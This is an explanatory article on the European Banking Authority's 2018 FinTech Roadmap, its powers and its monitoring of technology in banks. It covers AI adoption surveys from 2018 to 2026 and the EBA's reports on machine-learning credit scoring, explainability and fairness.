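# The European Banking Authority's FinTech Roadmap and its monitoring of innovation in banks

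## The EBA and its 2018 FinTech Roadmap

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is the European Union agency that writes common rules for banks and payment firms and promotes consistent supervision of them across the member states. On 15 March 2018 it published a FinTech Roadmap, its work programme on financial technology for 2018 and 2019. The Roadmap set five priorities and announced a FinTech Knowledge Hub, a forum for supervisors to share their knowledge of new technologies. Artificial intelligence had a small part in the programme but has a larger one in the agency's work now. The EBA's *Digital finance* page lists AI and machine learning first among the three areas of innovation the agency is following in 2026.

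The EBA took its definition of FinTech from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The term covers technology-enabled financial innovation that could lead to new business models, applications, processes or products and has a material effect on financial markets, institutions or services. In the Roadmap, the EBA (2018) interprets "FinTech firm" broadly to include established banks as well as newcomers. A savings bank that uses a machine learning model to score loan applicants is therefore doing FinTech in the EBA's sense, as is a company that runs a payments app.

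### What the EBA can oblige anyone to do

The competent authorities, not the EBA, supervise individual banks day to day. These are the national supervisors and, for its tasks in the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB). When European Union legislators gave the ECB those tasks, they wanted the EBA to keep all its existing powers and continue developing the single rulebook, the banking rules that apply in every member state. A bank therefore answers to its supervisor for the credit model it uses, and the EBA influences the bank mostly through that supervisor.

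The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010) established the EBA, and the agency's FinTech work rests on two of its provisions. Article 1(5) sets the EBA's aims, which include financial stability, consumer protection, consistent supervision, equal conditions of competition and the prevention of regulatory arbitrage (firms seeking out the laxest rules). The EBA (2018) named Article 9(2) as its legal basis when it announced the Roadmap. That article requires the EBA to "monitor new and existing financial activities" and allows it to "adopt guidelines and recommendations". The requirement to take account of technological innovation in everything it does came later, in a December 2019 amendment to Article 8.

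The force of the EBA's work depends on the instrument it chooses. Its reports are not binding. In the discussion paper that preceded the Roadmap, the EBA (2017) described them as factual summaries of its own analysis.

The EBA sends its opinions to the European Parliament, the Council (where national governments sit) and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. It can write an opinion without being asked, and the recipients are free to ignore it, though they do not always do so. In opinions from 2014 and 2016, the EBA recommended bringing certain virtual-currency businesses under the anti-money-laundering directive, and by August 2017 the legislators were working on this change.

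Guidelines carry more weight. The EBA addresses them to competent authorities or to financial firms, and both must "make every effort to comply". Within two months, each competent authority must tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to. If it refuses, it must give its reasons, and the EBA publishes the refusal. A supervisor can therefore refuse if it accepts some embarrassment. Banks probably have less freedom than this suggests, because a supervisor that has adopted the guidelines expects its banks to follow them.

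Draft technical standards can become law. The EBA may write one only where Parliament and the Council have delegated the matter in a specific law, and it must be technical, without "strategic decisions or policy choices". After a public consultation, the EBA sends the draft to the Commission, which has three months to decide whether to adopt it. If the Commission wants changes, the EBA has six weeks to respond. The final standard is published as a regulation or decision in the EU's Official Journal. The EBA's 2017 draft on strong customer authentication, the rule behind the second code or fingerprint that European banks ask for in online payments, went through this process. The EBA could not write such a standard for machine learning unless a law first provided for one.

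The EBA can also act when a supervisor fails to apply EU law. It can investigate and recommend a remedy, and the Commission can follow with a formal opinion. If the supervisor still does nothing, the EBA may, under narrow conditions, order the bank itself to comply. The procedure covers legislation and technical standards, but not guidelines.

### The 2017 mapping and its 31%

Until 2017 the EBA had mostly dealt with innovations one at a time. It warned consumers about virtual currencies in 2013, issued an opinion on crowdfunding in 2015, and in 2016 reported on automated financial advice with the EU agencies for insurance (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA). The three agencies are known as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs).

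The EBA's discussion paper of 4 August 2017 covered FinTech as a whole. The EBA explained that until the early 1990s each type of financial contract was offered by one type of firm, so authorities could sort firms into categories and supervise each category for its own risks. Since then, payments and loans were no longer tied to banks, and in some countries a much wider range of firms sold them separately. The EBA wanted to know who these firms were and who, if anyone, supervised them.

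In the spring of 2017, the EBA sent a survey to the competent authorities. Twenty-four countries answered, 22 of them EU members. They estimated that more than 1,500 FinTech firms were based in their territories, and they described 282 of them in detail. Of these, 18% were payment institutions under EU law, 11% investment firms, 9% banks and 6.5% electronic money institutions. National authorisation or registration schemes covered another 14%. About 31% fell under no European or national regime, and the authorities could not give the regulatory status of a further 8%.

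Many respondents to the consultation mentioned the 31% figure, and the EBA warned in the Roadmap against applying it to European FinTech in general, because of how the sample was chosen. Each authority had to describe at least five firms in each of four groups of services, and to report on unregulated firms as well as regulated ones, so the share depends on which firms the authorities chose. Authorities also knew less about firms outside their remit, and reported on them only on a "best efforts" basis. The EBA conceded that authorities might not all have classified firms in the same way. The figure could be too high or too low. The EBA thought the true number of firms was probably well above 1,500, because authorities overlook firms they do not supervise.

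The lack of a licence also does not always mean that a safeguard is missing. More than a third of the unregulated firms' services were things like price comparison, credit references or compliance checks. Only 12% of the firms with no regime or an unidentified one took possession of customers' money, against 63% of those under EU rules. The 12% works out to about 13 firms out of 282. The EBA concluded that the differences between countries deserved a closer look and that some of them might have good reasons.

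### From consultation to Roadmap

The consultation closed on 6 November 2017 with 63 responses, 15 of them confidential. The respondents listed on the EBA's *Approach to financial technology (Fintech)* (2017) page include the European Banking Federation, Swedbank, IBM and the University of Pavia. Many respondents, including established banks, feared that newcomers would face lighter rules and asked for "same activities, same risks, same rules, same supervision". The EBA agreed only in part. When a product carries the same risk for consumers whoever sells it, the rules for selling it should be alike. But a firm's risk of failure depends on everything it does, so supervisors set capital requirements for whole firms, and those requirements can rightly differ between firms.

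The European Commission gave the ESAs new tasks in its *FinTech Action plan* (2018), published on 8 March 2018, a week before the Roadmap. In the accompanying workplan, the Commission asked them to identify best practices for regulatory sandboxes and innovation hubs by the end of 2018. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product under supervision, sometimes with lighter rules, while an innovation hub is a contact point where firms ask how the rules apply to them. According to Agence Europe's *23 new initiatives to keep EU competitive in age of FinTech*, the ESAs also had until the end of 2018 to assess the costs and benefits of a common European framework for cyber tests.

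The EBA worked these requests into its own list, which came to five priorities:

- **The regulatory perimeter**, the line between activities that need a licence and activities that do not. The EBA would compare how countries license FinTech firms and how they run sandboxes and hubs. It planned no sandbox of its own: in the questions and answers published with the Roadmap, the EBA (2018) dealt with that idea in one word, "No".
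- **Business models and prudential risks.** The EBA would interview banks, trade bodies and academics about how FinTech was changing the business, and study what new technologies did to a bank's soundness.
- **Cybersecurity**, with guidelines on information technology risk, common methods for supervisors, and work towards a shared framework for testing banks' defences through simulated attacks.
- **Consumer issues**, such as firms whose legal status customers cannot make out, national barriers to selling across borders, and the treatment of virtual currencies.
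- **Money laundering and terrorist financing**, covering FinTech firms, their technology suppliers, and the tools banks use to identify customers remotely.

The discussion paper had proposed six areas of work. The EBA merged one of them, the resolution of failing banks, into the licensing work. It gave cybersecurity a heading because respondents had stressed it, although it said the problem was much broader than FinTech.

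The EBA's plan for prudential risks listed AI, biometrics and distributed ledgers as candidates for "use cases". The EBA would choose concrete applications of such technologies and assess the potential benefits and risks of each for banks. AI was also relevant to consumer work planned for 2019 on financial exclusion through big data algorithms and on credit scoring that is opaque to applicants.

The discussion paper raised the concern that a lender with enough data can divide its customers into ever finer risk groups, and that people in some of those groups may find credit more expensive or unavailable. They may also be unable to learn why. A model can even discriminate by sex without receiving that information, if it reconstructs it from other variables. Respondents were divided, and some denied that AI led to exclusion. The EBA kept the item, but put it in the programme's second year and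 promised only to assess whether the risk needed immediate action. The 2017 survey also suggests that the topic was a low priority, since its list of 17 named innovations had no entry for AI. The nearest entries, big data analytics and robo-advice, reached 5% and 4%.

### What the EBA delivered

The EBA delivered most of the programme, though much of it was late. The perimeter study, due before the end of 2018, came out in July 2019 as the *Report on Regulatory perimeter, regulatory status and authorisation approaches* (2019). In its announcement, the EBA (2019) described a shift from unregulated to regulated activities, notably in payment initiation, where a firm starts a payment from a customer's account at another institution. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which predates the Roadmap, had brought that service under regulation, so part of the gap that concerned respondents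 in 2017 was already closing independently of the Roadmap. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA report on approaches relating to FinTech activities* (2019), a law-firm summary, records very little national legislation that moved the perimeter. Financial Institutions News adds that the EBA saw no need for further action, except possibly to monitor light capital requirements for new FinTech banks.

The table lists other parts of the plan alongside their outcomes. Its sources include *Publications on Financial Innovation*, a list on the EBA's website, and the press release in which the EBA (2019) presented its study of payment firms.

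| Planned work | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and perimeter | End of 2018 | EBA report, July 2019 |
| Sandboxes and innovation hubs | End of 2018 | Joint ESA report with best practices, early 2019 |
| Business models and prudential risks | 2018 | Two reports on banks, July 2018; one on payment and e-money firms, July 2019 |
| Virtual currencies | 2018 | EBA report on crypto-assets, early 2019 |
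| Barriers to cross-border services | 2018 | EBA report, 2019 |
| Cyber-testing framework | End of 2018 | Joint ESA advice on costs and benefits, 2019 |
| Outsourcing guidelines | 2018 | Guidelines, February 2019 |
| Information technology risk guidelines | 2018 | Guidelines, November 2019 |
| Guidelines on money-laundering risk factors | Consultation in 2018 | Consultation, February 2020 |
| Financial exclusion and opaque credit scoring | 2019 | No separate publication on the EBA's list |

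The delays matter less than they might appear to from the column of outcomes, since the EBA had called its timetable indicative and several items slipped by only weeks or months. The EBA's choice of instruments is more revealing. Its work specific to FinTech ended almost entirely in reports and advice, which are not binding. The guidelines on outsourcing and on information technology risk carry weight with supervisors, but they apply equally to a bank's ordinary computer systems, and the EBA includes neither in its list of innovation publications. The Roadmap had left open the possibility of guidelines on sandboxes, but the ESAs issued only best practices.

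The EBA considered turning its guidelines on licensing payment firms into a binding technical standard, but from the start it put off the decision until at least 2019 so that supervisors could first gain experience with the guidelines. It gave no such explanation for the item on credit scoring, a subject that was later covered in a broader 2020 report on big data and advanced analytics.

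## How the EBA finds out which technologies banks use

Article 9(2) gives the EBA the task of monitoring innovation, which means continually collecting and analysing information on new technologies and business models. The EBA gathers this information on many banks at once, mostly from the banks themselves, and a bank faces no consequences for unimpressive answers. A supervisor, by contrast, assesses one bank, can inspect its systems and can order it to fix problems. Monitoring itself creates no obligations, but the EBA can use the findings later. In an overview of 19 December 2025, the EBA (2025) lists guidelines, consumer warnings and advice to legislators among the possible results.

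### Where the information comes from

The Roadmap made the FinTech Knowledge Hub the common forum for this work. Competent authorities would form its core, and the EBA wanted them to meet established banks, newcomers, other FinTech firms and technology providers there. Besides sharing knowledge, the Hub was to improve supervisors' contact with firms and help track how FinTech affects business models and the links between financial firms. It was also to promote technological neutrality (the principle that rules and supervision should neither favour nor penalise a particular technology) and to work with similar national and EU initiatives.

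In July 2018 the EBA described the Hub as "newly established". The December 2025 overview covers much the same work but does not mention the Hub. The EBA probably no longer uses the name but continues the Hub's contacts under other headings.

Most of the EBA's figures come from its risk assessment questionnaire. Twice a year the EBA asks a sample of banks about profits, funding, loans and operational risk, and includes a few questions on technology. The sample grew from 37 banks in autumn 2017 to 85 in the spring 2026 round, published as the *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026). The EBA names the participating banks but publishes only their combined answers, so outsiders cannot check a particular bank's answers against what it does.

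Interviews give the EBA reasons as well as numbers, but they cover far fewer banks. The EBA also gets information from national authorities. Those that run regulatory sandboxes and innovation hubs meet in the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, where they can compare the products firms bring to them. The forum produced a 2025 factsheet on BigTechs, the large technology companies moving into finance.

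Firms can also use a public web form to tell the EBA about an "innovative application", which can be a new or changing product, service, business model or internal process, or the underlying technology. In a second part of the form, they can describe any rule or supervisory practice that stands in the way. The reports are probably skewed towards complaints about rules, since a firm has more reason to fill in the form when a rule obstructs its product than when the product has turned out to be risky.

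### The two studies of July 2018

On 3 July 2018 the EBA published the first two products of the Roadmap, which show how it combines these channels. For its *Report on the impact of FinTech on incumbent credit institutions' business models* (2018), staff interviewed 15 banks between October and December 2017 and put questions to the 37 banks in the autumn questionnaire. They also spoke to competent authorities and used the responses to the 2017 discussion paper. Most of the banks were systemically important, meaning their failure could harm the wider financial system, and the EBA warned that the findings applied mainly to such banks.

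The report sorts banks into three types:

- **Proactive** banks had ambitious strategies and growing investments in FinTech. Some had thought their plans through, while others were racing to be first without a clear assessment of the risks.
- **Reactive** banks either waited and followed at a steady pace, or copied their competitors for fear of being left behind.
- **Passive** banks had more urgent problems, such as large stocks of bad loans, or were simply reluctant to change.

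The EBA saw risks both in passive banks and in front-runners that changed their business without a clear objective. It did not publish how many banks were of each type, so the classification cannot serve as a baseline for later years.

Most of the percentages in the report cover banks' expectations and investments. All the surveyed banks expected FinTech to raise their revenues, 97% hoped it would bring in new customers, and 92% saw opportunities to cut costs and keep existing customers. About 76% reported investing in FinTech firms, for example through venture capital funds. The benefits had not yet appeared in the banks' accounts, and banks struggled to link any change in costs or revenue to a particular project.

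The EBA described adoption in words instead of percentages. It reported that many banks already used online banking, mobile banking and biometrics in their ordinary business, and that interest in cloud computing was growing. Big data, machine learning and blockchain were still mostly at an exploratory stage.

The second study, the EBA's *Report on the prudential risks and opportunities arising for institutions from FinTech* (2018), carried out the Roadmap's plan to analyse use cases. Each is an existing banking or payment activity to which banks apply, or are thinking of applying, a new technology. Asking about "blockchain" in general would have been of little help to a supervisor, because the risks depend on what the bank does with it. The EBA chose its cases by looking at activity in each country, at what supervisors needed to understand and at where banks wanted to invest, and it tried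 to cover as many technologies as possible. There were seven:

- fingerprint recognition for logging in to mobile banking, already widespread
- robo-advisors that give automated investment advice, still uncommon in banks
- big data and machine learning for credit scoring, which some banks were using or piloting for retail customers
- distributed ledgers (shared databases of the blockchain type) and smart contracts for trade finance, at the stage of trials
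- distributed ledgers for sharing identity checks on corporate customers, which was only a theoretical design
- mobile wallets for contactless payment, already common in some countries
- moving a core banking or payment system to the public cloud, which banks were exploring

For each case the EBA described the technology and how the process works, then set out the risks and opportunities. With fingerprints, for example, the customer registers a phone with the bank and activates the function, and the phone's reader then replaces the password. The EBA noted that a customer cannot change a stolen fingerprint the way they can change a password. Another risk is that a relative allowed to register a fingerprint on the same phone can make payments from the customer's account if the banking app accepts every fingerprint the phone accepts. Banks also come to depend on phone manufacturers they have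 no control over. The opportunities are that customers have fewer passwords to forget and the bank may spend less on its call centre.

The method is good at finding concrete risks like these before supervisors meet them in practice. Its main weakness is its assumption, which the EBA states openly, that banks will implement the technology properly. Many bank technology failures come from poor implementation, so the analysis leaves out much of what would worry a supervisor. The EBA made no recommendations and stressed that it did not intend to favour or discourage any technology. By December 2025 the emphasis had shifted, and the EBA now describes the aim of its monitoring as supporting the adoption of new technologies while ensuring that banks manage the risks.

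### The adoption figures, 2018 to 2026

In the EBA's questionnaire, 60% of banks were using big data analytics in 2018 and 64% in 2019. In its factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (25 September 2025), 92% of banks were deploying AI, and the other 8% were testing it or discussing possible uses. Of the surveyed banks, 55% were using newer kinds of AI, either general-purpose or agentic, in consumer-facing processes. General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks and usually builds on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Agentic AI uses such models to carry out actions with a high degree of autonomy.

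The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), a news article on a speech by the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. "Significant" banks are the mostly large ones that the ECB supervises directly.

| Date | Banks | Technology | In use | At an earlier stage |
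|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EBA questionnaire | Big data analytics | 60% | 30% piloting or developing |
| 2019 | EBA questionnaire | Big data analytics | 64% | 23% piloting or developing |
| September 2025 | EU banks | AI of any kind | 92% | 8% piloting or discussing |
| September 2025 | Surveyed EU banks | General-purpose or agentic AI, consumer-facing | 55% | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Significant euro area banks | Generative AI | Nearly 90% | – |

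The EBA asked about AI in more detail in its spring 2026 questionnaire, so this table has no row for it. The questionnaire listed 19 use cases, from transaction monitoring to the maintenance of cash machines, and asked which AI techniques the bank used for each, with "not used" as an option. It also asked, for broader groups of uses, who had developed the AI and where the bank hosted it. The passage on AI at banks in the *Risk Assessment Report of the European Banking Authority* (2026), published in June, describes adoption as accelerating but gives no percentage.

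In the same round, about 80% of banks saw risks or challenges in relying on technology providers from outside the European Economic Area, and most of those had taken at least some action. This reliance is as relevant to AI as to other software. The opening summary of the EBA's announcement of the autumn 2026 results, *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026), covers capital, liquidity and operational threats and includes no figure for AI adoption.

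### How much the percentages can bear

Small samples make small changes hard to interpret. One bank moves a result by 2.7 percentage points in a sample of 37, as in 2017, and by 1.2 points in the present sample of 85. The rise in big data analytics from 60% to 64% would therefore amount to one or two banks in a sample of 37, and three or four in a sample of 85.

That rise looks less like steady progress given the rest of the 2018 and 2019 answers, in which the share of banks using, piloting or developing big data analytics fell from 90% to 87%. If banks had only moved from trials into use, this share would have stayed the same. Some banks may have abandoned their trials, the EBA may have surveyed a slightly different set of banks, or respondents may have classified the same project differently in the second year. The combined results don't show which of these happened.

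The banks' answers are also not all independent of each other. The 85 banks in the spring 2026 sample include Erste Group in Austria and its subsidiaries in Czechia, Romania and Slovakia. In 2018 the EBA observed that some banking groups develop a technology centrally and then distribute it to their subsidiaries. If Erste did this with an AI tool, one decision by the group could change four answers, or nearly 5% of the sample.

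The figures of 60% for 2018 and 92% for 2025 should not be read as a single trend, because the first is for "big data analytics" and the second is for "AI", which overlap but are not the same. A bank can use big data analytics by analysing millions of transactions with conventional statistics, and it can use AI by buying a tool that drafts the minutes of meetings. In 2025 the EBA defined AI very broadly, as machine-based systems that have varying levels of autonomy and generally adapt to data and context, and its examples range from credit scoring to drafting meeting minutes. Some of the 28-point difference between 2019 and 2025 must be real growth, given how much the technology improved, but the figures do not show how much.

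The 55% and the ECB's figure of nearly nine in ten are not comparable either. The 55% covers only consumer-facing processes, while the ECB's figure dates from a year later, comes from mostly large banks, and covers generative AI wherever a bank uses it. "Consumer-facing" is also a loose category, since one of the most common uses the EBA found was helping call-centre staff handle requests, where the customer still talks to a person.

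Comparisons over time are safer where the term stays the same. The EBA's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence, also based on the questionnaire, compared banks' AI initiatives with those of 2022 and found that most had moved beyond the pilot stage. But the EBA keeps changing its questions. In the autumn 2025 round, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2025) asked how many outside firms supplied a bank's AI, why the bank used them and what made the dependence hard to manage. Half a year later the EBA asked about techniques, developers and hosting. Apart from changes of name, the two samples differ only in that one Baltic bank replaced another, so the EBA had a good chance to measure change over six months. It chose to collect new detail instead. That was probably the better choice, because asking banks whether they use AI reveals little when 92% are deploying it and the rest are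 preparing to.

It is harder to establish how extensively banks use a technology. A bank with one chatbot and a bank that runs its fraud detection, credit scoring and document processing on AI both count once in the 92%. The 2018 results already suggested this problem. In July 2018 the EBA, using evidence from late 2017, described big data and machine learning as mostly exploratory, yet 60% of banks reported big data analytics as "in use" in 2018. Banks are unlikely to have moved that fast, and it is more likely that many of them counted limited or fairly conventional applications.

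The 19 use cases of spring 2026 are an improvement because they can show whether a bank uses AI for lending or only for paperwork. However, the techniques banks can select overlap. In its glossary, the EBA describes agentic AI as running on large language models and gives those models as its example of what general-purpose AI builds on. "Deep learning" and "natural language processing" are separate options, although a language model involves both. Two banks with the same chatbot could therefore tick different boxes. The EBA also did not ask how many customers a system affects, how many decisions it makes or how often staff overrule it. Lagarde's remark that most current uses involve limited autonomy, which The Brussels Times also reported, is more informative about how deeply banks use AI than any of the percentages.

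None of these figures measures risk, and cybersecurity shows how much banks' self-reports can differ from inspection findings. In the spring 2026 round, 56% of banks reported no cyberattack that had caused, or could have caused, a major incident, up from 49% in the previous round and 42% in the one before. The EBA took the rise as a sign that banks' defences seemed to have improved. It dates the 56% to the first half of 2026, although the questionnaire asked about the second half of 2025. In November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters poor scores.

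Both findings can be true, because the two groups of banks differ. A bank with weak controls can also go six months without an attack, or report none because it failed to notice one. But someone who saw only the questionnaire would have formed too favourable a picture.

The EBA can check banks' impressions of technology failures in general against the losses they must report to supervisors. Fewer banks named IT failures as a main driver of operational risk in spring 2026 than a year before. But losses from IT events rose from about €0.65 billion in 2024 to €0.73 billion in 2025, while the number of new events fell from about 46,000 to 26,000. The average loss per event roughly doubled, although the totals include some adjustments for earlier years.

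The June 2026 report has no comparable loss data for AI. The closest substitute is a new question in the spring questionnaire, in which the EBA asked banks where AI had made them more vulnerable to technology incidents. Four of the five kinds of incident listed mainly involve attacks or manipulation, such as deepfake impersonation or automated phishing, and the fifth covers malfunctions of an AI system. The EBA asked which kinds banks had experienced, but not how often they had occurred or how much they had cost.

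## From big data to machine learning: what the EBA says a trustworthy model needs

The three ESAs published their *Joint Committee Final Report on Big Data* (2018) on 15 March 2018, the same day as the Roadmap. It drew on 68 responses to a December 2016 discussion paper. Many respondents were concerned about ever finer risk groups, as the EBA would be in its 2017 paper, and some gave the example of people in flood-prone areas who might struggle to insure their homes. The ESAs had found little evidence of such harm so far, and judged overall that the benefits of big data currently outweighed the risks (*ESAs weigh benefits and risks of Big Data*, ESMA, 2018). They thought new legislation would be premature because several relevant laws had only just taken effect or had yet to do so, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which applied from May 2018.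 In the meantime, they invited firms to develop good practices for their algorithms, for consumer protection and for telling customers how they use data.

### Machine learning for credit scoring

The EBA looked at lending more closely in July 2018, when it examined credit scoring as one of seven use cases. A traditional credit score uses a limited set of facts, such as payslips and entries in credit registers, and the developer largely decides how to combine them. With machine learning, the bank can use far more data. The EBA took four categories from an article by Hurley and Adebayo: data from the borrower, including how long they spend reading the loan terms; purchase histories and other data held by brokers or governments; public information from the internet; and social media posts. The bank converts this data into a usable format and uses it to train an algorithm. Over many rounds, the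 training gives more weight to the variables that help predict default and discards the rest.

The few EU banks that used such tools preferred verified data to social media data, which could put people who share little online at a disadvantage. The EBA saw a risk that an algorithm would keep false or reversed causal relations that a person would have spotted. If the model kept learning after its launch, a supervisor might not be able to tell which version was in use or how the bank had calibrated it.

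The opportunities included faster decisions, interest rates that follow risk more closely, and credit for people without a credit history, such as recent immigrants. The EBA called this last benefit speculative because there was no evidence for it. It also described a risk that could reverse the benefit. If a model wrongly rejects recent immigrants, the bank makes no loans to them and collects no repayment records, so it has no data to correct the mistake when it retrains the model.

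### Four pillars, followed through one model

In January 2020 the EBA published its *Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics*. Advanced analytics uses techniques beyond ordinary business reporting, often machine learning, to make predictions or recommendations from large amounts of data. The EBA described what a bank needs to use these techniques under four "pillars": data management, technological infrastructure, organisation and governance, and analytics methodology. It made no policy recommendations in the report and set no supervisory expectations.

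A bank that wants a model to score consumer loan applications might begin with several years of loan records showing each borrower's income and account movements, and whether they repaid. Data management covers the quality of these records and the bank's right to use them. Under the GDPR, the bank needs a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as the customer's consent to a specific purpose. It also has to deal with missing incomes and duplicate entries before training, because the algorithm will otherwise process the flawed records as if they were accurate.

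Technological infrastructure means the platforms and computing power the bank uses to store the data and run the model. It can also cause errors. For example, if the historical database records "income" as net pay but the live application form records it as gross pay, a sound model will give wrong scores from its first day.

The analytics methodology covers data preparation, modelling and monitoring. The main danger in modelling is overfitting, where a model matches the old loans very closely but predicts new ones badly. The EBA described a standard precaution in its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021), which deals with the models banks use to set their own capital. The bank divides its data into three samples. It fits the model on the first, uses the second to choose settings such as the model's complexity, and measures performance on the third. Loans from a later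 period give a tougher test, because the economy may have changed.

Organisation and governance determine who may approve the model, who may overrule it and whether those people understand it. They still matter after launch. If the bank starts selling loans through a comparison website, its new applicants may differ from the people whose records trained the model, and more of them may default than the scores imply. Someone has to notice this, decide whether to retrain the model and record which version was used for each decision.

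### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Alongside the pillars, the EBA listed "elements of trust" that a bank should respect throughout. They are ethics, explainability and interpretability, fairness and the avoidance of bias, traceability and auditability, data protection, data quality, security, and consumer protection. Traceability means that the bank can reconstruct the steps and choices behind a result. Several elements depend on explainability, since a bank that can't explain a refusal will struggle to answer a complaint about it.

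In the 2020 report, the EBA calls a model explainable if people can understand its internal behaviour directly, which is known as interpretability, or if someone can justify its output by the main factors that led to it. A model can therefore be explainable without being interpretable. Transparency means making the data, variables, algorithm and training method available for outside inspection, and the EBA counts explainability as one element of it. Access alone doesn't ensure understanding, because a bank could publish every number in a large neural network and readers would still not know why the model had refused a loan.

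A bank that buys a scoring model as a black box sends the vendor an applicant's details and receives only a score, so it has neither interpretability nor transparency. It may still be able to justify the output. If it resubmits the application with no overdrafts instead of three, and the score rises from 540 to 610, it knows that overdrafts were important. But this only works for details the bank can change. If the vendor adds purchase histories from a data broker, the bank can't test their effect and may give the applicant the wrong reason. It also doesn't know whose loans the vendor used for training, so it can't judge whether the model suits its own customers. The EBA recognised in 2020 that models sold as black boxes could be a risk. Its second condition offers little protection unless the bank's contract gives it access to the missing information.

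The definition is harder to apply to random forests. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. According to the EBA, a tree with two levels has at most three questions and four possible predictions, but one with ten levels can have 1,023 questions and 1,024 predictions. A random forest combines many trees, each trained on a different random selection of the data. A forest of 500 ten-level trees can contain 511,500 questions. That is too many for a person to read, but in 2020 the EBA grouped random forests with the more explainable methods.

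The grouping can only be based on the second condition. One common way to meet it is to calculate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the variables behind it. Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk of default for an average applicant. Taking account of one applicant's low income alone raises this to 11%, their overdrafts alone to 10%, and both together to 16%. Income adds 3 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.5 points. Overdrafts add 2 or 5 points, an average of 3.5. The two values add up to 8 points, the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average applicant's.

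A bank can use the same calculation on a neural network, so it is not a reason to rank forests higher. The EBA may have been thinking of a single decision tree, which a person can read if it is small. In 2021 it was more precise and classed only "simple decision trees" with regression among the traditional techniques. It also cautioned that Shapley values and similar tools rest on mathematical assumptions and that each gives only a partial understanding of a model.

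### Fairness when the sensitive attribute is gone

Under the 2020 report, a fair model must protect groups against direct and indirect discrimination. A lender discriminates directly if it scores applicants lower for being women, and indirectly if it uses a neutral-looking variable that has much the same effect. The EBA named unrepresentative data as one of many possible causes of bias.

An invented example shows why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough. A bank has records of 500 women and 500 men who applied for loans. Its loan officers approved 60% of the women and 80% of the men, whatever their working hours. The bank trains a model to imitate these decisions, removing sex from the data but keeping whether each applicant worked part-time.

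| Working hours | Women | Men | Approved by loan officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 400 | 100 | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Full-time | 100 | 400 | 380 of 500 (76%) |

The model no longer uses sex as an input, but it still learns that officers approved part-time workers less often. If the bank accepts everyone whose predicted chance of approval is at least 70%, it accepts all the full-time workers and refuses all the part-time ones. It then approves 20% of women and 80% of men, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 60. A check for unrepresentative data would not detect this problem, because the records cover every past applicant. To discover the gap, the bank has to keep data on sex for testing, even though the model doesn't use it. That is harder for attributes such as ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally prohibits firms from processing.

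The bank could train the model on repayments instead of its officers' decisions. Suppose 12% of part-time workers and 6% of full-time workers default, women and men who work the same hours default at the same rate, and the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. It again approves 20% of women and 80% of men. This time the model's risk estimates are accurate, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the result is fair, because the bank also refuses the 88% of part-time workers who would have repaid, most of whom are women.

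The EBA addressed this kind of case in its follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023). It argued that distinguishing customers by risk does not in itself violate their fundamental rights if the model works well, complies with the law and has sound governance. It conceded that people might interpret "undue differentiation" differently and asked legislators to clarify the point in the AI Act, then under negotiation. When a non-financial variable turns out to predict risk, the EBA also expects the bank to find out how it affects a borrower's finances and whether a financial variable would predict default at least as well. In the example, the bank could try income in place of working hours, which might lead it to accept part-time workers who earn enough. The gap would probably shrink but not disappear, since women's and men's incomes also differ.

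### Models that set a bank's capital

The 2021 and 2023 papers deal with internal ratings-based (IRB) models, which let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, use its own estimates of credit risk to calculate how much capital it must hold against its loans. If the estimates are too optimistic, the bank holds too little. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation therefore sets detailed conditions for these models. One is the "use test", which requires the ratings to also play an essential role in the bank's risk management and credit approval. This keeps banks from building a model only to reduce their capital.

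The EBA went further in its discussion paper than it had in 2020. When announcing the paper, the EBA (2021) said its aim was to set supervisory expectations, although the paper was preliminary and not binding. Its 17 questions covered where banks used machine learning in IRB models, how they dealt with overfitting, how often they planned to update the models, when people could intervene and how banks ensured explainability. The EBA also asked whether the AI Act or the GDPR's limits on keeping data caused difficulties.

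It received 14 responses, three of them confidential. The consultation page, *Discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (EBA, 2021), lists the 11 public respondents: eight associations, the advisory firms Mazars and Prometeia, and one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. At most four individual banks responded, even if all three confidential responses came from banks. No consumer group appears on the public list. The EBA advised caution in interpreting the responses, because respondents had little experience and were partly describing what they expected to do.

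Respondents mainly used or planned to use machine learning to estimate the probability of default, especially to rank borrowers by risk. Calculating the actual default rate for each rank requires at least five years of data, and newer kinds of data often don't go back that far. Banks also used machine learning to select variables and to build "challenger" models against which they test the official one. One *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* describes a more ambitious use, a component that assesses the text of large companies' annual reports as part of their rating. Few respondents mentioned using machine learning to value collateral, but supervisors in several countries believed this was more common than the responses suggested.

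Respondents disagreed about what was holding banks back. AFME, which represents large banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, named uncertainty about supervisors' expectations as one of the main challenges. The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) disputed that machine learning is more complex than traditional methods and said it depended on the application. GBIC has a point, since a regression with enough terms can be harder to follow than a small decision tree, and the EBA had acknowledged that no clear line separates simple from advanced models. In an academic survey, Hurlin and Pérignon weighed the prospect of better risk measurement against the fear that opaque internal models could make the financial system less stable.

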